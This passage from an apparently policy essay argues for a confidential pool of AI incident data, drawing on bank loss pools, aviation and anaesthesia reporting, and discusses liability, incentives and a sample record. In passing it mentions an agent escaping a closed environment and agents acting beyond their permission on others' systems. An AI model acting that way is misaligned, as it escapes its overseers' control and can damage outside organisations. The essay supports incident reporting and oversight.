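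Trout and colleagues ran into the same problem with real data. They built indexes of AI incidents and AI use for 2023 to 2025. Incidents rose almost fourfold and use rose about 19-fold, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. The size of the fall depends heavily on which measures are used. Public incidents per dollar companies spent on access to AI models fell by 91%, but OpenAI's content moderation actions per message fell by only 12.5% between 2024 and 2025. Trout and colleagues warn that three yearly figures can't establish a trend, and that their incident index mixes actual harm with attempts that the companies blocked.

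Token counts can be misleading because models that reason at length use far more tokens for the same task. Gross income is an imperfect measure too, and ORX still uses it. A pool could collect requests, hours and tokens, and report rates for each type of product instead of one overall rate. Like a bank pool, it would have to keep each member's figures confidential from its rivals.

### Old records and shared suppliers

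Banks could combine ten years of losses because lending and payments change slowly. AI agents change much faster. Trout and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks agents can complete doubles about every four months. That makes nine doublings in three years, so the agents in the newest records of a three-year pool could handle tasks about 500 times as long as the agents in the oldest records could. If an AI incident took as long to reach the pool as the average bank loss, 435 days, agents could by then handle tasks about 12 times as long as when the incident happened. Members could use only the latest year of data, but then they would have just the ten incidents in the last row of the earlier table.

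Risk estimates can be good without much data, at least for technology that changes slowly. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers put the frequency of serious incidents at about one in 400 reactor-years, with almost no accident data. A later study found that this was the right order of magnitude, unlike a government report's estimate of one in 20,000. Trout and colleagues think the insurers' inspections and engineering staff help explain their accuracy. But a reactor changes little over decades, so an inspector's judgement of it stays valid for longer than a judgement of an AI agent whose model changes every few months.

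Information about what causes AI incidents stays useful longer than data on how often they happen. An agent with more access than it needs is dangerous whichever model it runs on, and so is a test environment accidentally left connected to the internet.

Pooled statistics also assume that members' failures are mostly independent, but AI companies often rely on the same models and contractors. According to Trout and colleagues, three developers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. In the testing incidents of 2026, one contractor's mistake affected four developers.

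Suppose that all 800 deployers in the pool use models from those three developers, and that a year passes without a certain kind of disaster. For failures that begin at a deployer, such as a badly written instruction, the pool has 800 firm-years of data and can put the rate below 0.4% a year. For failures that begin in the model, it has only three developer-years, so the 3/*n* rule gives a limit of one failure a year at each developer, which is too high to be useful. Recruiting another 800 deployers would halve the limit for deployers' own failures but leave the limit for model failures unchanged.

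Customers can protect themselves to some extent. Trout and colleagues say that most companies that build applications keep a second developer's model ready as a backup. A backup limits the damage from an outage, but it may not help with a flaw that nobody notices.

Shared suppliers make a pool more useful for finding causes. One deployer that receives a few strange answers from a model may blame its own instructions. If 20 deployers report the same strange answers within a week, the fault is probably in the model, and the pool's other 780 members can switch it off or watch it more closely. Members would therefore most want to hear quickly about these shared failures, which also make the pool's statistics unreliable.

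### Lawsuits and secrets

People and companies often say they don't report incidents because they fear legal liability, according to Wei and Heim. In one survey they cite, 72% of doctors said they would be more likely to report incidents if courts couldn't obtain the reports. Some firms keep fewer records so that they have less to hand over.

The banks' solution for unsettled lawsuits would not transfer well to AI. ORX's exemption mainly hid the amount a bank expected to pay. An AI developer facing a wrongful death case would worry far more about disclosing its explanation of what went wrong, which is the part other developers need. Withholding the whole report until the case ended could delay it for years.

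Aviation's approach is more promising. With some exceptions, the regulator can't use reports to NASA's scheme to punish the people who made them. For AI, a law could keep the pool's copy of a report out of court but still let people suing a company obtain its own logs and emails, so they would lose no evidence they would have had without the pool. Without such a law, members' lawyers would probably cut so much from the reports that nobody could learn much from them.

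Confidentiality matters more for some records than others. Trout and colleagues argue that much AI incident data is less sensitive than data on cyberattacks, because knowing how often a model invents facts doesn't help an attacker or reveal anyone's personal details. That argument works well for everyday errors, but it doesn't cover a report on how an agent escaped from a closed environment, which could be dangerous to share until every developer has fixed the flaw. Wei and Heim note that developers have also been reluctant to share facts about their models and training data, which investigators might need to explain a failure.

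Pooling AI incident data may also raise antitrust concerns. American insurers can legally pool their claims data under the McCarran-Ferguson Act, according to Trout and colleagues. Wei and Heim list antitrust rules among the matters policymakers should clarify before AI companies share safety information. The antitrust risk is probably manageable, as it is for pooled loss records.

### Why would a company join?

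Banks joined pools partly because outside data could help them qualify for a lower capital charge. American railways had no comparable incentive. When the Federal Railroad Administration copied aviation's voluntary reporting scheme and also had NASA run it, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Having a trusted custodian was evidently not enough to get most companies to join.

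Insurers could give deployers a reason to share incident data. In the 1980s, American malpractice insurers and anaesthetists began the Closed Claims Project, which analyses confidential insurance claims and turns them into safety advice. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who followed the advice. Deaths from anaesthesia fell from about one in 10,000 patients in the 1970s to one in 100,000 in the 1990s, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Drugs and equipment improved over the same period, so nobody can credit the project with the whole fall. The project is still the best precedent for an AI pool, because its advice came from studying the causes of a limited number of serious cases.

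An AI insurer could similarly offer a discount to customers that report incidents, or make reporting a condition of cover. But insurers compete with each other, and Trout and colleagues admit that insurers have often kept their data to themselves. Trout and colleagues expect the same with AI by default, but argue that it would be a mistake, because the data loses its value within months and so gives little lasting advantage. This rapid loss of value also makes the data less useful to a pool.

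Frontier developers are harder to reach through insurance. Ordinary insurers can't cover the worst disasters a model might cause, and Trout and colleagues direct most of their plan at companies further down the supply chain. For developers, they point to nuclear power as a precedent. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American operators realised they carried large uninsured risks. They set up an institute that inspects plants and pools incident data, and a mutual insurer that rewards good results with lower premiums. The operators had a strong common interest, because a disaster at one plant could turn the public against all of them. AI developers may be in a similar position, although they compete more directly than local power companies did.

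Governments could also require companies to report incidents, but that doesn't guarantee that the companies will get any data back. Argentina's central bank collected loss data for years without returning it to the banks. According to Trout and colleagues, much of what companies must report under the EU's AI Act will also be available only to the authorities.

### A workable form

A pool could start with deployers that use AI agents for similar work, such as customer service, and include the developers whose models they use. Members would need to record events in the same format. In the invented example below, a retailer's customer service agent misreads the returns policy after a model update and pays €400 to each of 3,000 customers who aren't entitled to it.

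| Field | Entry | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting firm | The retailer's name | The custodian only |
| Root event | An update to the model on 3 March | All members |
| Reference number | The same for every firm that the update affected | All members |
| Type | Harm, not a near miss | All members |
| Model and version | The developer's name for it | All members |
| Financial cost | €1.2 million, paid by the retailer | Members see "€1–5 million" |
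| People harmed | None | All members |
| Use | 200,000 requests that month | The custodian, which publishes combined rates |
| Failed control | Nobody had limited the refunds that the agent could approve | All members |
| Remedy | A person must approve refunds above €100 | All members |

Trout and colleagues, and Dixon and Frase, already propose most of these fields. The reference number and the measure of use follow ORX, which used reference numbers to connect the parts of an event that affected several businesses. Here the custodian would assign the number, so that members could see that 12 records described one faulty update. The retailer stays anonymous, but the developer must be named because other deployers need to know which model failed. Developers may dislike this, but they would get early warning of faults that their customers might otherwise never report.

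The custodian needs to know who sent each record, as Italy's DIPO does, so that it can ask questions and connect records. It also has to be independent. A contractor that tests models for the members would have a conflict of interest when its own mistake caused an incident, and an association of developers would have one whenever a deployer blamed a model. An accounting firm, as at ORX, or a public body without regulatory powers would be a better choice. Trout and colleagues suggest NIST's centre for AI standards as custodian of their voluntary database, and would let individual employees as well as companies report to it, so that it could learn of incidents a member had left out.

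Most of the records in the pool would be near misses. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and less than 1% caused major harm, and an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. If that ratio held for AI, 30 severe incidents would come with up to 9,000 near misses. If the retailer had capped refunds from the start, its record would be a near miss with no cost, and other members could learn from it that the cap works.

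The definition of a reportable incident has to be precise. Wei and Heim describe American states that didn't require companies to report the theft of encrypted data. Some companies didn't report thefts even when the thieves had also taken the key, and consumer complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. An AI pool might require a full report whenever an agent acts beyond its permission on another organisation's systems, whether or not it does damage. For trivial errors, members could send only a monthly count, so the custodian isn't overwhelmed.

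Members should get causes before statistics. Within a couple of weeks of a report, the custodian could send members a short notice describing the failed control and how to check for the same weakness, leaving out the cost and the firm's name. It could withhold details of a security flaw until the affected developers had fixed it. Once a year, it could report rates of common failures for groups of similar companies. Estimates of the rarest disasters would have to wait, perhaps indefinitely, so members should rely on scenarios and technical tests instead.

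An AI incident pool would be closer to Britain's GOLD, whose members mainly read about each other's failed controls, than to ORX. Someone would therefore have to edit every notice by hand to hide its source.

### Would the public gain anything?

Critics could fairly object that a members-only pool serves its members. A bank that reduces its operational losses mostly saves its own money, so its interests partly overlap with its customers'. When an AI system harms outsiders who can't easily sue, its developer has less reason to care. The pool would let companies discuss such harms in private, while the people affected might never find out what happened. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that insurers have sometimes helped their customers bury damaging information. Companies could also cite the pool to argue that legislators need not require public reports.

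The available evidence gives the critics some support. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study by Kesari, which found that identity theft complaints fell by an average of 10.1% where companies had to report data breaches to state attorneys general. Companies may have become more careful because the authorities would hear of their failures. No comparable study shows that the banks' pools prevented losses.

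Supporters of a pool can reply that mandatory reports miss a great deal. Laws usually require reports only of severe harm, and Wei and Heim say there is consensus that companies shouldn't be punished for reporting their own near misses. Requiring public reports of every near miss would probably lead companies to look for fewer of them. A confidential pool can collect near misses, and the public benefits if deployers fix the faults, even if people outside the pool never read the reports.

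Some of the conflict would disappear if the pool had obligations to outsiders. The custodian could publish yearly totals for each type of failure, as the European authorities do for technology incidents at financial firms, and let independent researchers study the records under a confidentiality agreement, as some have done with ORX's data. It could compare members' reports with the AI Incident Database and ask about missing cases, as DIPO does with press reports. Before accepting a record, it could also require the member to notify any outside organisation or person its system had harmed.

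The pool would not be a substitute for reporting to the authorities. Its agreement should state that adding a record to the pool never satisfies a legal duty to report, and that members can't use the pool's confidentiality rules to justify withholding the facts from a regulator or a victim.
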